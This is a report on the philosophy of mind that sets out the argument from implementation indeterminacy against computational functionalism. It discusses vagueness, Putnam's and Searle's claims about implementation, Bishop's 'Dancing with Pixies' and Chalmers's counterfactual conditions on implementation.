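# Implementation indeterminacy as an argument against computational functionalism

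## Computational functionalism and what it means to implement a computation

The argument from implementation indeterminacy is directed against computational functionalism, the view in the philosophy of mind that a system is conscious because it implements a computation of the right kind. Its premises are that it is always determinate whether a system is conscious, but not always determinate which computation a physical system implements. The conclusion is that consciousness cannot consist in implementing a computation.

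"Determinate" here means that there is a fact of the matter, whether or not anyone can find it out. This report calls the claim about consciousness the *determinacy premise* and the claim about computation the *implementation premise*. Philosophers dispute both, and much of the dispute depends on what people mean by "indeterminate" and how to decide what a brain or a machine is computing.

### Consciousness and functionalism

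"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, which a system has if there is something it is like to be that system, in the phrase Thomas Nagel made standard. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, give as examples the feeling of a scraped knee, the visual experience of colour and the taste of chocolate. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish this from access consciousness, which a mental state has when its information is available across the system for reasoning, report and action, and from self-consciousness, the awareness of oneself as a subject. The distinction matters for the determinacy premise, which is about whether anything is felt at all. Borderline cases of access consciousness would be unsurprising, because information can be available to more or fewer of a system's processes.

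Functionalism is the view that what makes something a particular mental state is its role, which consists of what causes it, what it causes, and how it interacts with the system's other states. Chandaria and colleagues compare mental states to a heart, which is a heart because it pumps blood, whether it is made of muscle or plastic. Functionalists consider internal states as well as outward behaviour. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined "super-Spartans" who feel pain but have trained themselves never to wince or complain. Someone who considered only their behaviour would have to conclude that they feel nothing. A functionalist can point to the internal states that still register the damage and produce a wish for it to stop.

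Computational functionalism is narrower than functionalism in general because it adds that the roles that matter are computational. Its defenders therefore expect that silicon running the right computation could support a mind as well as neurons can. A functionalist can reject the added claim. For example, the role of pain may include its effects on hormones and on the regulation of a living body, and that role may involve more than processing data.

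A computational functionalist needs a claim about what the brain itself computes. Even if a computer could simulate anything that obeys physical laws, including the brain, it wouldn't follow that the mind is a computation. Meteorologists simulate storms without supposing that storms compute anything. People often cite the Church-Turing thesis here, but Chandaria and colleagues point out that it concerns which mathematical functions a step-by-step procedure can compute, and leaves open which physical processes are computations. A stronger, physical version of the thesis would imply that the brain can be simulated, but we would still need a reason to think that the simulation preserved whatever consciousness depends on.

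"What it computes" is also ambiguous. It can mean the function from inputs to outputs or the method for getting from one to the other. Bubble sort and merge sort, for example, are different methods that turn the same jumbled list into the same ordered list. According to Campero and colleagues, most philosophers who defend computational functionalism mean the method. Putnam and John Searle, the two best-known sceptics about implementation, also raised their doubts about the method.

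### Sufficing for consciousness, and being what it consists in

People use "computational functionalism" for two claims, one stronger than the other. The *sufficiency claim* is that any system that implements the right computation is conscious. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) defends a general version of this claim, that the right kind of computational structure suffices for having a mind. The stronger *constitution claim* is that being conscious just is implementing such a computation. *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, a forum essay critical of the view, formulates it strongly. In that formulation, computation is the essence of consciousness, a thing is conscious if and only if it implements a particular kind of program, and that program fully encodes its experience.

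A dualist, who thinks consciousness is something beyond the physical, can accept the sufficiency claim but reject the constitution claim. As Campero and colleagues note, a law of nature might connect certain computations with certain experiences. The computation and the experience would then be distinct but always occur together, like an electric current and its magnetic field.

Chalmers's example of digestion helps to show what the constitution claim adds. Digestion, like every physical process, implements some computation. But a desktop computer could implement the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation isn't what makes the process digestion. Computational functionalists think that a mental process, by contrast, is mental because of the computation it implements. Campero (2024), in *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*,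 writes that on this view a system is conscious "in virtue of" its functional organisation, described in computational terms.

The argument as stated above targets the constitution claim, but it may also threaten some forms of dualism. *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness* (2006) argues that if our concept of a conscious state is both sharp and correct, then common versions of functionalism are false, and so are common versions of dualism that merely correlate consciousness with complex physical or functional properties. If that is right, a law tying a sharp property to an unsharp one also faces a problem, though extending the argument to such laws takes an extra step.

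### Automata and the simple mapping account

The argument depends on what it means to "implement" a computation, which has not yet been explained. Computations in the mathematical sense are abstract. Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, observes that computational models have no location in space or time and take no part in causal interactions. A Turing machine described in a textbook is abstract in this way, so it cannot be in pain. The candidates for consciousness are physical systems, such as a brain or a particular computer. A functionalist who says that the right computation makes a system conscious must therefore explain how a physical system has to be related to an abstract computation in order to implement it.

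Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, argues that cognitive science needs an account of implementation that doesn't appeal to anybody's mind. If what a brain computes depended on people's beliefs and interests, a computational explanation of the mind would rely partly on minds.

The simplest computations to work with are finite-state automata. A finite-state automaton is a finite set of states together with a rule that fixes, for each state, which state comes next. Take two states, A and B, and the rules

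$$A \to B, \qquad B \to A.$$

If this automaton starts in A, it runs ABABAB and so on indefinitely. A and B are defined only by the rules and have no size, colour or meaning. Many automata also take inputs and give outputs. Their rules have the form $(S, I) \to (S', O')$: in state $S$ with input $I$, go to state $S'$ and produce output $O'$. Rescorla uses the example of a lift serving two floors. It has four states (door open or closed, first floor or second) and four buttons. One rule is that if the door is closed, the lift is on the first floor and someone presses "up", the next state is door closed, second floor.

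What would make it true that a physical object implements the two-state automaton? The oldest influential answer goes back to Putnam's papers of the 1960s and has the name *simple mapping account*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives it in two clauses. A physical system performs a computation just in case

1. there is a mapping from the system's physical states to the states of the computation, and
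2. for every transition $s_1 \to s_2$ in the computation, if the system is in a physical state that maps to $s_1$, it then goes into a physical state that maps to $s_2$.

In short, the physical transitions mirror the abstract ones.

The mapping involves two choices that are easy to confuse. In physics, an object typically has uncountably many possible states, but our automaton has only two, so many physical states must count as the same computational state. The *grouping* is the choice of which physical states go together, and the *labelling* is the choice of which symbol, such as 0 or 1, each group stands for.

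The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the account with a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature climbs from $T$ to $T+1$, $T+2$ and $T+3$. Put $T$ and $T+2$ in one group, labelled 0, and put $T+1$ and $T+3$ in another, labelled 1. The rock now goes through 0101, and by the simple mapping account it implements our two-state automaton, with 0 and 1 in place of A and B. Other mappings work on the same four temperatures:

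| Mapping | $T$ | $T+1$ | $T+2$ | $T+3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same two groups, labels swapped | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three groups | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Swapping the labels changes the symbols but not the pattern of transitions. Regrouping changes the automaton, so the last row is a three-state machine with the rules 0→1, 1→2 and 2→0. But not every grouping gives an automaton with a fixed successor for each state. If we group $T$ with $T+1$ and $T+2$ with $T+3$, we get 0011, in which 0 is followed once by 0 and once by 1.

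The obvious objection is that the rock isn't doing anything. The sun warms it from $T$ to $T+1$, but in the evening a rock at $T$ would cool down. Clause 2 allows this because it covers only what actually happens. Most later accounts of implementation require more, for example that one physical state cause the next. One of the main questions about the argument is whether such requirements remove the indeterminacy or only reduce it. The simple account is too liberal to accept as it stands, but it makes the role of grouping and labelling easy to see.

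### Three senses of "indeterminate"

A property is **vague** if it has borderline cases, in which it is neither determinately present nor determinately absent. Rescorla mentions a recipe's instruction to sauté a chicken until it is "nicely browned", and a cook who stops a little early has neither clearly followed it nor clearly failed to. Implementation could also be vague. Chalmers requires that each physical state "reliably" cause the right successor, and a worn circuit that does so most of the time may be a borderline case. The *vagueness version* of the argument relies on such cases.

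**Multiplicity.** A physical system can implement several computations at once. Similarly, a dozen eggs in a box form both two rows of six and six columns of two, and nothing makes either one *the* arrangement. Chalmers remarks that the machine on his desk is running a text editor, a clock program and various sub-computations of these, and that in general there is no canonical mapping from a physical object to "the" computation it performs. This doesn't worry him, because whether the machine implements any given computation is still an objective question. The *multiplicity version* of the argument starts from the idea that it should worry him if a system's experience has to go with one of its computations and nothing in the system favours one over the others.

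**Dependence on an observer.** According to the *observer version* of the argument, a physical state has a computational role only because an observer assigns it one, just as a pebble on a general's map stands for a regiment only because the officers agree that it does, and would stand for a supply depot if they agreed on that instead. Searle took this view when he claimed that his wall could count as running a word processor under a suitable interpretation. More recently, Lerchner (2026) argued in *The Abstraction Fallacy* that symbolic computation is not an intrinsic physical process. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) interprets him as concluding that computation presupposes consciousness and so cannot constitute it.

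The fact that a system implements many computations does not show that what it computes depends on an observer, though writers easily move from the first claim to the second. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), for instance, observes that one physical system may realise distinct computations under different mappings, and concludes that what a system computes is contingent on the mapping an observer uses. Sprevak points out that if implementing a computation requires only that a suitable mapping exist, then it makes no difference whether anyone has noticed the mapping. The warming rock objectively implements both the two-state machine and the three-state machine, even on a planet with no observers. To reach observer dependence, one has to add that a system computes only what someone takes it to compute, and that claim needs its own argument.

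Rescorla calls some indeterminacy about computation harmless. For example, a "memory location" could mean a physical place in the machine or a virtual address whose physical place changes. He thinks that for most formalisms nothing settles which is meant, but a designer can stipulate one reading. The indeterminacy is a problem for computational functionalism because stipulation doesn't seem able to settle whether a system is in pain. If it could, we could end the pain by choosing a different reading of "memory location".

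### Where the argument came from

The two premises have separate histories. Doubts about implementation come from Searle and from Putnam, who helped found functionalism and later turned against it. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reports Putnam's 1988 claim that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. He points out that if this is true, and implementing the right automaton suffices for a mind, then rocks have minds. This argument does not need the determinacy premise, because its conclusion is already absurd. The indeterminacy argument relies on a much weaker claim about implementation, since it needs only a few cases in which there is no fact of the matter about what a system implements. But it also depends on the determinacy premise, which is a substantial claim about consciousness that has to be defended.

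That claim comes from a literature on vagueness that was mostly not about computers. *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008) sets out four necessary conditions for conceiving of any borderline case and argues that "conscious state" cannot meet all of them. The philosopher Michael Tye also came to think that borderline consciousness makes no sense. According to a review of his *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he avoids having to draw a sharp line between conscious and non-conscious matter by holding that the most basic constituents of physical reality are already conscious.

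*Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, another forum essay, argues that computation is "fuzzy" and belongs to our map of a system, not to the territory, whereas consciousness, on the essay's realist assumptions, is not fuzzy. "Fuzzy" suggests vagueness, while "our map" suggests dependence on an observer, and these require different premises about consciousness. The first requires that consciousness has no borderline cases, and the second that it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation. Someone could accept the second premise while thinking that a frog is a borderline case of consciousness.

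## The argument step by step, and when it is valid

The determinacy premise is about consciousness and the implementation premise is about computation, so the two can't conflict until something connects them. For example, the right to vote depends on date of birth and has no borderline cases, while maturity has many. These facts are consistent because nobody thinks that people may vote if and only if they are mature. If a law made that the rule, the right to vote would have borderline cases too.

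Computational functionalists connect consciousness to computation in the way this law would connect voting to maturity. Write $c$ for "the system is conscious" and $m$ for "the system implements $C$", where $C$ is the computation in which consciousness supposedly consists. In its vagueness version, the argument has three premises:

1. For every possible system, it is determinate whether $c$.
2. For some possible system, it is not determinate whether $m$.
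3. For every possible system, it is determinate that $c$ if and only if $m$.

The last of these is the *bridge*. It is supposed to follow from the constitution claim, because if being conscious just is implementing $C$, no possible system could do one without the other. The three premises are inconsistent, so anyone who accepts the determinacy and implementation premises has to give up the bridge. The implementation premise needs only one possible system, built or not, because a claim about what consciousness is must also hold for merely possible systems.

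### Two published versions

Michael Antony's version, in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, is that if our concept of a conscious state is sharp and correct, then common versions of functionalism are false. This conditional doesn't mention computation. The concept has to be correct "at least in respect of its sharpness" because a concept can be sharp and wrong. People once thought biological species had sharp boundaries, and evolutionary theory showed that the boundaries are blurred. A functionalist can grant that we think of consciousness as all-or-nothing and reply that we are making the same sort of mistake.

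The theories at risk all appeal to complex properties, and this complexity plays roughly the same role in the argument as the implementation premise. If we remove or weaken the components of a complex property one at a time, we can expect to reach a case in which it is unclear whether enough is left. In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?*, Antony says that many people who take conscious states to be complex physical states, or to be realised by them, have to accept that our concepts of consciousness are vague. To apply his conditional to computational functionalism, we need only add that implementing $C$ is a complex functional property. That seems safe to assume for most candidates for $C$, though a theory on which a very simple computation suffices for consciousness might escape the argument.

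Simon draws a milder conclusion in *Vagueness and Zombies*. He observes that the leading analyses of consciousness use vague terms, so if "phenomenally conscious" is not vague, each can be at most approximately correct. A more precise version of one of them could still be exactly correct.

The 2024 forum essay *Computational functionalism probably can’t explain phenomenal consciousness* argues more directly from the fuzziness of computation to the conclusion that consciousness can't be computation. Its realism covers both whether there is an experience and what it is like. It targets the strong form of the constitution claim, on which the program specifies every aspect of the experience. The essay ends a sequence that also contains a quite different argument. In *Is the mind a program?*, EuanMcLean (2024) doubts that the brain has a software level between its behaviour and its biophysics.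 This doubt would remain even if implementation were perfectly determinate.

A footnote in the essay allows that consciousness might come in degrees, with the program fixing the degree. This is compatible with the determinacy premise, just as a sound can be very faint and still definitely be present. Simon likewise accepts that experiences can be more or less intense, but denies that it could be only partly true that a system is conscious.

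### Deriving the contradiction

To check that the premises really are inconsistent, we need some rules for reasoning with "determinate". Perkins, in *Vagueness and the Philosophy of Perception*, a doctoral dissertation, uses a standard set. Read $\Delta p$ as "it is determinate that $p$" and $\nabla p$ as "it is vague whether $p$", where

$$\nabla p \;\leftrightarrow\; (\neg\Delta p \,\wedge\, \neg\Delta\neg p).$$

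This is the definition of a borderline case in symbols. The derivation relies on two rules. If a conditional is determinate and its "if" part is determinate, then so is its "then" part:

$$\Delta(p \to q) \to (\Delta p \to \Delta q).$$

And anything that logic alone can prove is determinate. Perkins also assumes that whatever is determinate is true, but this derivation doesn't need it.

Take a system for which the bridge holds, $\Delta(c \leftrightarrow m)$, and which is a borderline implementer of $C$, $\nabla m$.

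1. The bridge gives $\Delta(c \to m)$, and therefore $\Delta c \to \Delta m$. But it is not determinate that the system implements $C$. So it is not determinate that it is conscious.
2. The bridge also gives $\Delta(\neg c \to \neg m)$, and therefore $\Delta\neg c \to \Delta\neg m$. But it is not determinate that the system fails to implement $C$. So it is not determinate that it lacks consciousness.
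3. Putting these together, $\nabla c$. The system is a borderline case of consciousness, which the determinacy premise rules out.

Perkins proves the general theorem that if a biconditional is determinate, then one side is vague exactly when the other is. Some philosophers could object to the steps because they think classical logic has no useful application to vague language. Everyone else has to accept that the vagueness version is valid, and can dispute only its premises.

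The argument requires the bridge to be determinately true. If the bridge were true but not determinately true, it could be determinate that our system is conscious, and true but not determinate that it implements $C$, without contradiction. A functionalist who takes this position has to accept that there is no determinate fact about whether the theory is right.

Perkins discusses a subtler response in the case of *representationalism*, the view that what a perceptual experience is like corresponds to the properties that perception attributes to things. Suppose "attributes" has two candidate precise meanings, and a given experience corresponds to property $F$ on one and property $G$ on the other. The experience corresponds to some property on either meaning, but there is no property to which it determinately corresponds. A functionalist could similarly hold that consciousness corresponds to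 some computation on every way of making "implements" precise, but to a different one each time. Perkins worries that the representationalist version would give one fact about an experience two separate and complete explanations, but he treats this as a drawback and leaves the option open.

### What follows from sufficiency alone

The sufficiency claim, $\Delta(m \to c)$, is only half of the bridge, and it doesn't produce the contradiction. Chalmers, for example, requires that a system's physical states "reliably" cause the right successor states. Suppose, for illustration, that a circuit implements $C$ if it gets 99.9% of its transitions right, doesn't if it gets 60% right, and is a borderline case at 95%.

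| Transitions right | Implements $C$? | Conscious, by the full bridge? | Conscious, by sufficiency and determinacy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 95% | Borderline | Borderline, contrary to the determinacy premise | Yes |
| 60% | No | No | Left open |

The answer for the 95% circuit is "yes" because of the sufficiency claim and the determinacy premise together. If the circuit were determinately unconscious, then by the sufficiency claim it would determinately not implement $C$. But it is a borderline case of implementing $C$, so it is not determinately unconscious. By the determinacy premise, it is therefore determinately conscious. The same reasoning applies to every borderline implementer. The other half of the bridge, $\Delta(c \to m)$, combined with the determinacy premise, makes every borderline implementer determinately unconscious. With that premise, the full bridge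 therefore implies that any borderline implementer is both determinately conscious and determinately unconscious, which is a contradiction.

A dualist who thinks that a law of nature attaches consciousness to $C$, and makes no claim about what else might be conscious, can therefore accept both of the argument's other premises. On this view, consciousness extends through the whole borderline region. If some circuits are not conscious, it must also stop at an exact point beyond that region. The philosopher Philip Goff finds such exact cutoffs deeply implausible. He argues that property dualists, who hold that physical things have non-physical conscious properties, need extremely precise laws if they treat vagueness as a feature of language and believe that some but not all large objects are conscious. Under such laws, a slight change to one fundamental particle could decide whether a large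 object is conscious. He thinks these dualists should instead conclude that all large objects are conscious.

### The argument from identity

The constitution claim is an identity claim, which suggests a shorter argument that doesn't need the bridge. By Leibniz's law, if $x$ and $y$ are the same thing, then whatever is true of $x$ is true of $y$. The property of being conscious never has borderline cases, but the property of implementing $C$ sometimes does, so they are different properties. The forum essay relies on this kind of reasoning twice, once for its main conclusion and once to argue that the program must specify every aspect of an experience, since otherwise the experience would have a feature that the program lacks.

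The weak point is the claim that the property of implementing $C$ has borderline cases. We know that the phrase "implements $C$" has borderline cases, but Perkins argues that inferring a property with borderline cases from such a phrase is invalid in general. One of his examples is the phrase "small number". Suppose it is vague whether 20 is small. We can say that "small" expresses one of many precise properties, such as being less than 19, being less than 20 or being less than 21, and that it is vague which. Every number either has or lacks each of these properties, so it can be vague whether 20 is small even though there is no property that 20 vaguely has.

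His argument that the step can fail uses Gareth Evans's proof that identity is never vague, and doesn't assume this picture of vagueness. Every object $w$ is determinately identical to $w$. If it were vague whether $w$ is $z$, then $z$ would not be determinately identical to $w$. So $w$ would have a feature that $z$ lacks, and by Leibniz's law they would be different things. Now let "Fuzzy" be a name for the last small number. It is vague whether Fuzzy is 20. If the step from the name to the thing were valid, there would be some number such that it is vague whether that number is 20, which Evans's proof rules out. So a name or phrase can be vague even if there is nothing vague for it to stand for.

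The same reply can be made about "implements $C$". Getting at least 93% of the transitions right is a precise property, getting at least 94% right is another, and so on. It may be vague which of these properties the phrase expresses, but the argument from Leibniz's law doesn't rule out that being conscious is one of them.

The reply doesn't rescue the constitution claim as functionalists usually put it. Suppose being conscious is the 93% property. The phrase "implements $C$" doesn't determinately express that property, so "being conscious is implementing $C$" isn't determinately true, and the derivation with $\Delta$ still shows that the bridge fails. A functionalist could answer that "conscious" is also vague between these properties, and that the two phrases vary together, so they match whenever we set the same cut-off for both. This would restore the bridge, but "conscious" would then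 have borderline cases, and the determinacy premise would be false. Philosophers who believe in vague properties, as Tye did in 1990, can't use the reply, and for them the shorter argument remains available.

### What "indeterminate" means on two theories of vagueness

The derivation treats "determinate" as a symbol that obeys certain rules. How much the argument shows depends on what "determinate" means, and the two best-known theories that keep the classical tautologies give very different results.

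According to *epistemicism*, a vague word has a sharp cut-off that nobody can know. On this view, a circuit starts to implement $C$ at an exact figure, perhaps 93.7%. If "determinate" means that there is a fact of the matter, an epistemicist will say that the implementation premise in the vagueness version is false, because the 95% circuit either implements $C$ or doesn't. Consciousness and implementation then both have sharp boundaries, and the argument doesn't show that these boundaries differ.

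We could try to save the implementation premise by taking "determinate" to mean "knowable". If we do this throughout, the derivation is still valid, but the determinacy premise becomes the claim that we could always find out whether a system is conscious. Few people who accept the original premise would accept that. The bridge changes too, since we must now be able to know that a system is conscious if and only if it implements $C$. If we switch meanings halfway, so that the premise about consciousness concerns facts and the premise about implementation concerns knowledge, the argument is invalid. For example, someone can know that a glass contains water without knowing whether it contains H₂O, even though water is H₂O.

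Epistemicists do have a narrower notion of a borderline case. Timothy Williamson, the theory's best-known defender, says we can't know where a word's cut-off lies because tiny changes in how people use the word would move it in ways we can't track. Perhaps "implements" is unstable in this way and "conscious" is not. Even then, it wouldn't follow that consciousness is something other than computation, because two words can stand for a single property even if we come to know where they apply in different ways.

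The argument has its full force for *supervaluationists*, who think that a vague word has many admissible precise meanings and that a sentence is determinately true when it is true on all of them. Suppose the admissible cut-offs for "reliably" run from 90% to 99%. The 95% circuit then implements $C$ on some cut-offs and not on others. If "conscious" has no borderline cases, whether the circuit is conscious can't vary with the cut-off. So whether or not the circuit is conscious, the bridge is false on some cut-offs and therefore not determinately true.

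Simon separates the theories by the logic they allow. Epistemicists can keep every classical tautology and rule of inference, while supervaluationists keep the tautologies but give up some of the rules. For example, many supervaluationists let us infer "determinately $p$" from $p$, but reject the conditional "if $p$, then determinately $p$". The derivation above uses neither the inference nor the conditional, so it doesn't depend on how this dispute turns out.

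On the supervaluationist reading, however, the conclusion is about a vague phrase. Consciousness could still consist in something computational that a better phrase would describe exactly. A functionalist could define implementation using 93%, but would have to explain why that figure matters for experience and 94% doesn't. Simon points out that even if his own argument for sharpness succeeds, it gives materialists no recipe for choosing one candidate over the others. An account of implementation could provide one by giving a principled reason for an exact boundary.

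### When the candidate computations agree

In the multiplicity version, a system may determinately implement each of the computations $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$, but it is indeterminate which of them is *the* computation that the system performs. The forum essay *Abandoning functionalism* takes its version of this premise from a 2024 work by Johnson, who claims that there are multiple ways to interpret a physical system as computing and "no privileged way to choose between them".

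This kind of indeterminacy needn't involve vagueness. Simon illustrates this with Saul Kripke's puzzle about addition. Kripke raised the possibility that nothing about a speaker settles whether "plus" means addition or some other function that agrees with addition on every sum the speaker has ever done. If so, it may be indeterminate what 67 plus 58 is, but "plus" still isn't vague in the way that "tall" is. We can still use the supervaluationist's method here and count something as determinate if it holds no matter which computation we choose as *the* computation.

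If $C_1$, $C_2$ and $C_3$ are all consciousness-relevant, then the system is conscious whichever one we choose. It is therefore determinate that the system is conscious, even though it is indeterminate which computation it performs. Similarly, Everest has no exact boundary with the surrounding rock, but its summit is more than 8,000 metres above sea level on every reasonable way of drawing one.

Simon makes the same point about a person. He discusses Brian Weatherson's argument that "phenomenally conscious" must be vague because the name "David Chalmers" is vague. Many slightly different collections of matter are equally good candidates for being David Chalmers, yet he is determinately conscious. Simon replies that these claims are consistent as long as every candidate is conscious.

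If the candidates disagree, the result depends on how the functionalist formulates the theory. On the ordinary sufficiency claim, a system is conscious if it implements at least one consciousness-relevant computation, and it doesn't matter what else it implements. There is trouble only on a theory that lets a single computation count:

| Candidate computations | If implementing any relevant one is enough | If only one counts and nothing selects it |
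|---|---|---|
| All relevant | Conscious | Conscious |
| Some relevant, some not | Conscious | Indeterminate |
| None relevant | Not conscious | Not conscious |

Only one of the six combinations conflicts with the determinacy premise, so showing that every system implements many computations does not prove that it is indeterminate whether any system is conscious. One would also have to show that the candidates include both relevant and irrelevant computations, and that implementing a relevant one is not enough by itself for consciousness.

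### Whether, what and how many

Multiplicity causes more difficulty for other facts about experience. Suppose that $C_1$ and $C_2$ are both consciousness-relevant, but that $C_1$ goes with an experience of red and $C_2$ with an experience of green. Then there is certainly an experience, but we can't say which. To rule this out, we would need a determinacy premise about *what* the experience is like, in addition to one about *whether* there is an experience. The forum essay assumes that there is an objective fact about both, so it can use the multiplicity version of the argument, which the weaker premise alone would not support.

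The stronger premise is open to dispute. Simon, who thinks it is always determinate whether a creature is conscious, accepts that it can be vague whether an experience is a pain or a tickle. But this vagueness might come only from the words "pain" and "tickle". The experience could have a completely precise character that falls between the two words, as a precise shade can fall between "red" and "orange". Functionalists can't give this explanation of the red and green case, because the experiences that go with $C_1$ and $C_2$ are clear cases of "red" and "green".

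Perkins's position is nearly the reverse of Simon's. He thinks there are no vague properties, so he holds that it is never vague whether a subject has a particular phenomenal character (a way an experience can feel). But he thinks it can still be vague whether a subject is conscious at all, because the subject may determinately have a functional property that is a borderline case of a phenomenal character. So we can't assume that if either of these facts is determinate, the other is too.

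The agreement of the candidates doesn't settle how many subjects there are. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are each enough for an experience, a system that implements both might contain one subject or two. Simon denies that his reply about David Chalmers commits him to many conscious beings, since all of the candidates might share a single state that suffices for consciousness. Anyone who uses the multiplicity version here must claim that the number of subjects is always determinate.

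### The premise each version still needs

The vagueness version of the argument requires a system for which it is borderline whether it implements *any* consciousness-relevant computation. A worn circuit that is a borderline case of running a clock program has no bearing on consciousness. Even a borderline case of implementing one consciousness-relevant computation may not be enough, because the same system might determinately implement another and be determinately conscious for that reason. Anyone who denies that a system of the required kind is possible has to explain how a system that implements a consciousness-relevant computation could be degraded step by step until it implements none, without ever passing through a borderline case.

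The multiplicity version needs an exclusivity premise, that exactly one of a system's computations fixes the fact in question. This premise has little appeal if the fact is whether the system has any experience, since a functionalist can let every relevant computation count. It has more appeal if the fact is what the experience is like, because we ordinarily suppose that a person looking at a tomato has one colour experience of it, not several incompatible ones. A functionalist who accepts exclusivity must then find something in the system that determines which computation fixes the fact.

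The determinacy premise does not help the observer version of the argument, because something can depend on observers and still be determinate. Whether a piece of paper is money depends on what people accept as money, but the notes in a shop's till are determinately money. Similarly, if implementation depended on an observer, what each system computes could still be determinate for each observer. The observer version instead needs the premise that consciousness is independent of interpretation, meaning that a system in pain would still be in pain if everyone who interprets it came to interpret it differently. Most people who believe pain is real will accept this, including many who think there are borderline cases of pain. A functionalist who accepts it has to show that computation is independent of interpretation too.

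## Whether computation depends on an observer's mapping

Supporters of the observer version usually start from a construction in an appendix to Putnam's *Representation and Reality* (1988). The construction is a way to group the physical states of almost any object so that the object counts as running any finite automaton we choose. Some philosophers conclude from it that computation is everywhere, and others that nothing computes until someone interprets it as computing.

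### Putnam's construction

*The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation* (Hemmo and Shenker, 2022) illustrates the idea with a system that changes its physical state every minute from 12:00 to 12:07.

| Time | 12:00 | 12:01 | 12:02 | 12:03 | 12:04 | 12:05 | 12:06 | 12:07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | $S_0$ | $S_1$ | $S_2$ | $S_3$ | $S_4$ | $S_5$ | $S_6$ | $S_7$ |
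| One grouping | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Another grouping | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The physical history is the same in both cases. Each of the eight states can be labeled 1 or 0, so the labels can form any of the $2^8 = 256$ strings of eight binary digits.

A string of digits is not yet an automaton. Like the 0011 that came from regrouping the warming rock's temperatures, 11110000 fits no two-state machine with fixed rules, although a larger machine that keeps count could produce it. Putnam's recipe avoids this problem by starting from the automaton:

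1. Choose an automaton and write out its run, such as ABAB.
2. Divide a stretch of time into as many intervals as the run has steps. Let $r_1, r_2, r_3, r_4$ be the sets of physical states that the object passes through in each interval.
3. Put together the sets that fall on the same letter, so that "$r_1$ or $r_3$" counts as A and "$r_2$ or $r_4$" counts as B.
4. Check the transitions. The object goes from an A-state to a B-state and back, as the rules require.

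The recipe works only if the object never returns to exactly the same physical state, since otherwise one state could land in two groups. Putnam therefore restricts the theorem to open systems, which interact with their surroundings. He argues that gravitational, electromagnetic and other outside influences keep changing such a system, so that even a rock that looks unchanging never has the same microscopic state twice. His theorem is that "every ordinary open system is a realization of every abstract finite automaton".

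Sprevak points out that ordinary computers also use disjunctive states like "$r_1$ or $r_3$", because one computational state can correspond to many arrangements of signals in different components. Anyone who wants to exclude Putnam's groups as artificial therefore has to say which disjunctions are acceptable and why.

### Searle's wall and Bishop's tea

Searle's argument about his wall is less formal. A wall contains more than $10^{25}$ atoms in constant motion, so he thinks some pattern in their motion almost certainly matches the pattern inside a computer running a word processor. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he concluded that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. On his view, a physical state is a 0 or a 1 only because someone treats it that way, whereas an object has its mass whatever anyone thinks.

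Putnam's theorem doesn't establish Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer, since a mapping can exist without anyone using it. Both positions are bad for computational functionalism because, if it were true, Putnam's would imply that there are far too many minds, and Searle's would imply that a system's experience depends on its interpreters.

Bishop's *Mechanical Bodies; Mythical Minds* (2004) turns the problem of too many minds into a *reductio ad absurdum* called "Dancing with Pixies". Suppose a robot is happy purely because it is executing a certain program, and we record the input it receives over some period. Once we know the input, the program's branches no longer matter. A rule such as "on input b go to state B, on input c go to state C" reduces to "go to B" if the input was b. We can also write out any loops in full, so the run becomes a single sequence of states $Q_1,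 Q_2, \dots, Q_n$. Over the same period, a cup of tea passes through physical states $S_1, S_2, \dots, S_n$ without repeating any. If we map each $S_i$ to $Q_i$, the tea goes through the same computational states as the robot. If going through them is enough for happiness, the tea is happy, and by the same reasoning experience is everywhere. Bishop finds this too implausible to accept, so he rejects the assumption that the program made the robot happy.

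He needs less than Putnam's theorem because the tea only has to reproduce the *trace* of one run. Chalmers had shown that a Putnam-style mapping for a whole automaton with inputs requires exponentially more physical states as running time increases. With two possible inputs at each step, there are $2^{300}$ possible input histories after 300 steps, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The trace involves only one of those histories. But a functionalist who thinks experience depends on the whole automaton, including the branches the robot didn't take, has no reason to think the tea is happy.

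### Chalmers's conditions on implementation

Chalmers accepts that the simple mapping account can't be right as it stands, and he adds conditions to it. First, the transitions must hold *counterfactually*, that is, in situations that don't arise. Putnam reads the rock's transitions off one actual history. If one more photon had hit the rock at the start, the rock might have left the chosen regions or crossed them in a different order. Chalmers requires the transitions to survive small disturbances like this. He also requires the rules to hold for states the system never enters. For an adding machine, this means it would have given the right answers to sums nobody typed in.

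Chalmers originally thought this condition did all the work. In 1996 he showed that it doesn't, using a system with a clock and a dial. The clock reliably runs through a sequence of states, and the dial stays wherever someone sets it. Take an automaton with the rules A→B, B→A and C→A. If it starts in A it never reaches C, so we use another dial setting to cover C:

| | Clock 1 | Clock 2 | Clock 3 | Clock 4 |
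|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A | B | A | B |
| Dial at 2 | C | A | B | A |

The group for A now contains four combinations of clock and dial. From any combination, the system will reliably move to one that maps to the correct next state, at least until the clock runs out. Almost anything has a clock and a dial, and if the rock didn't, we could put a wristwatch inside it. Chalmers responds that automata without inputs are too simple to model the mind. Their states only form lines that end in loops, so a system needs very little structure to match them.

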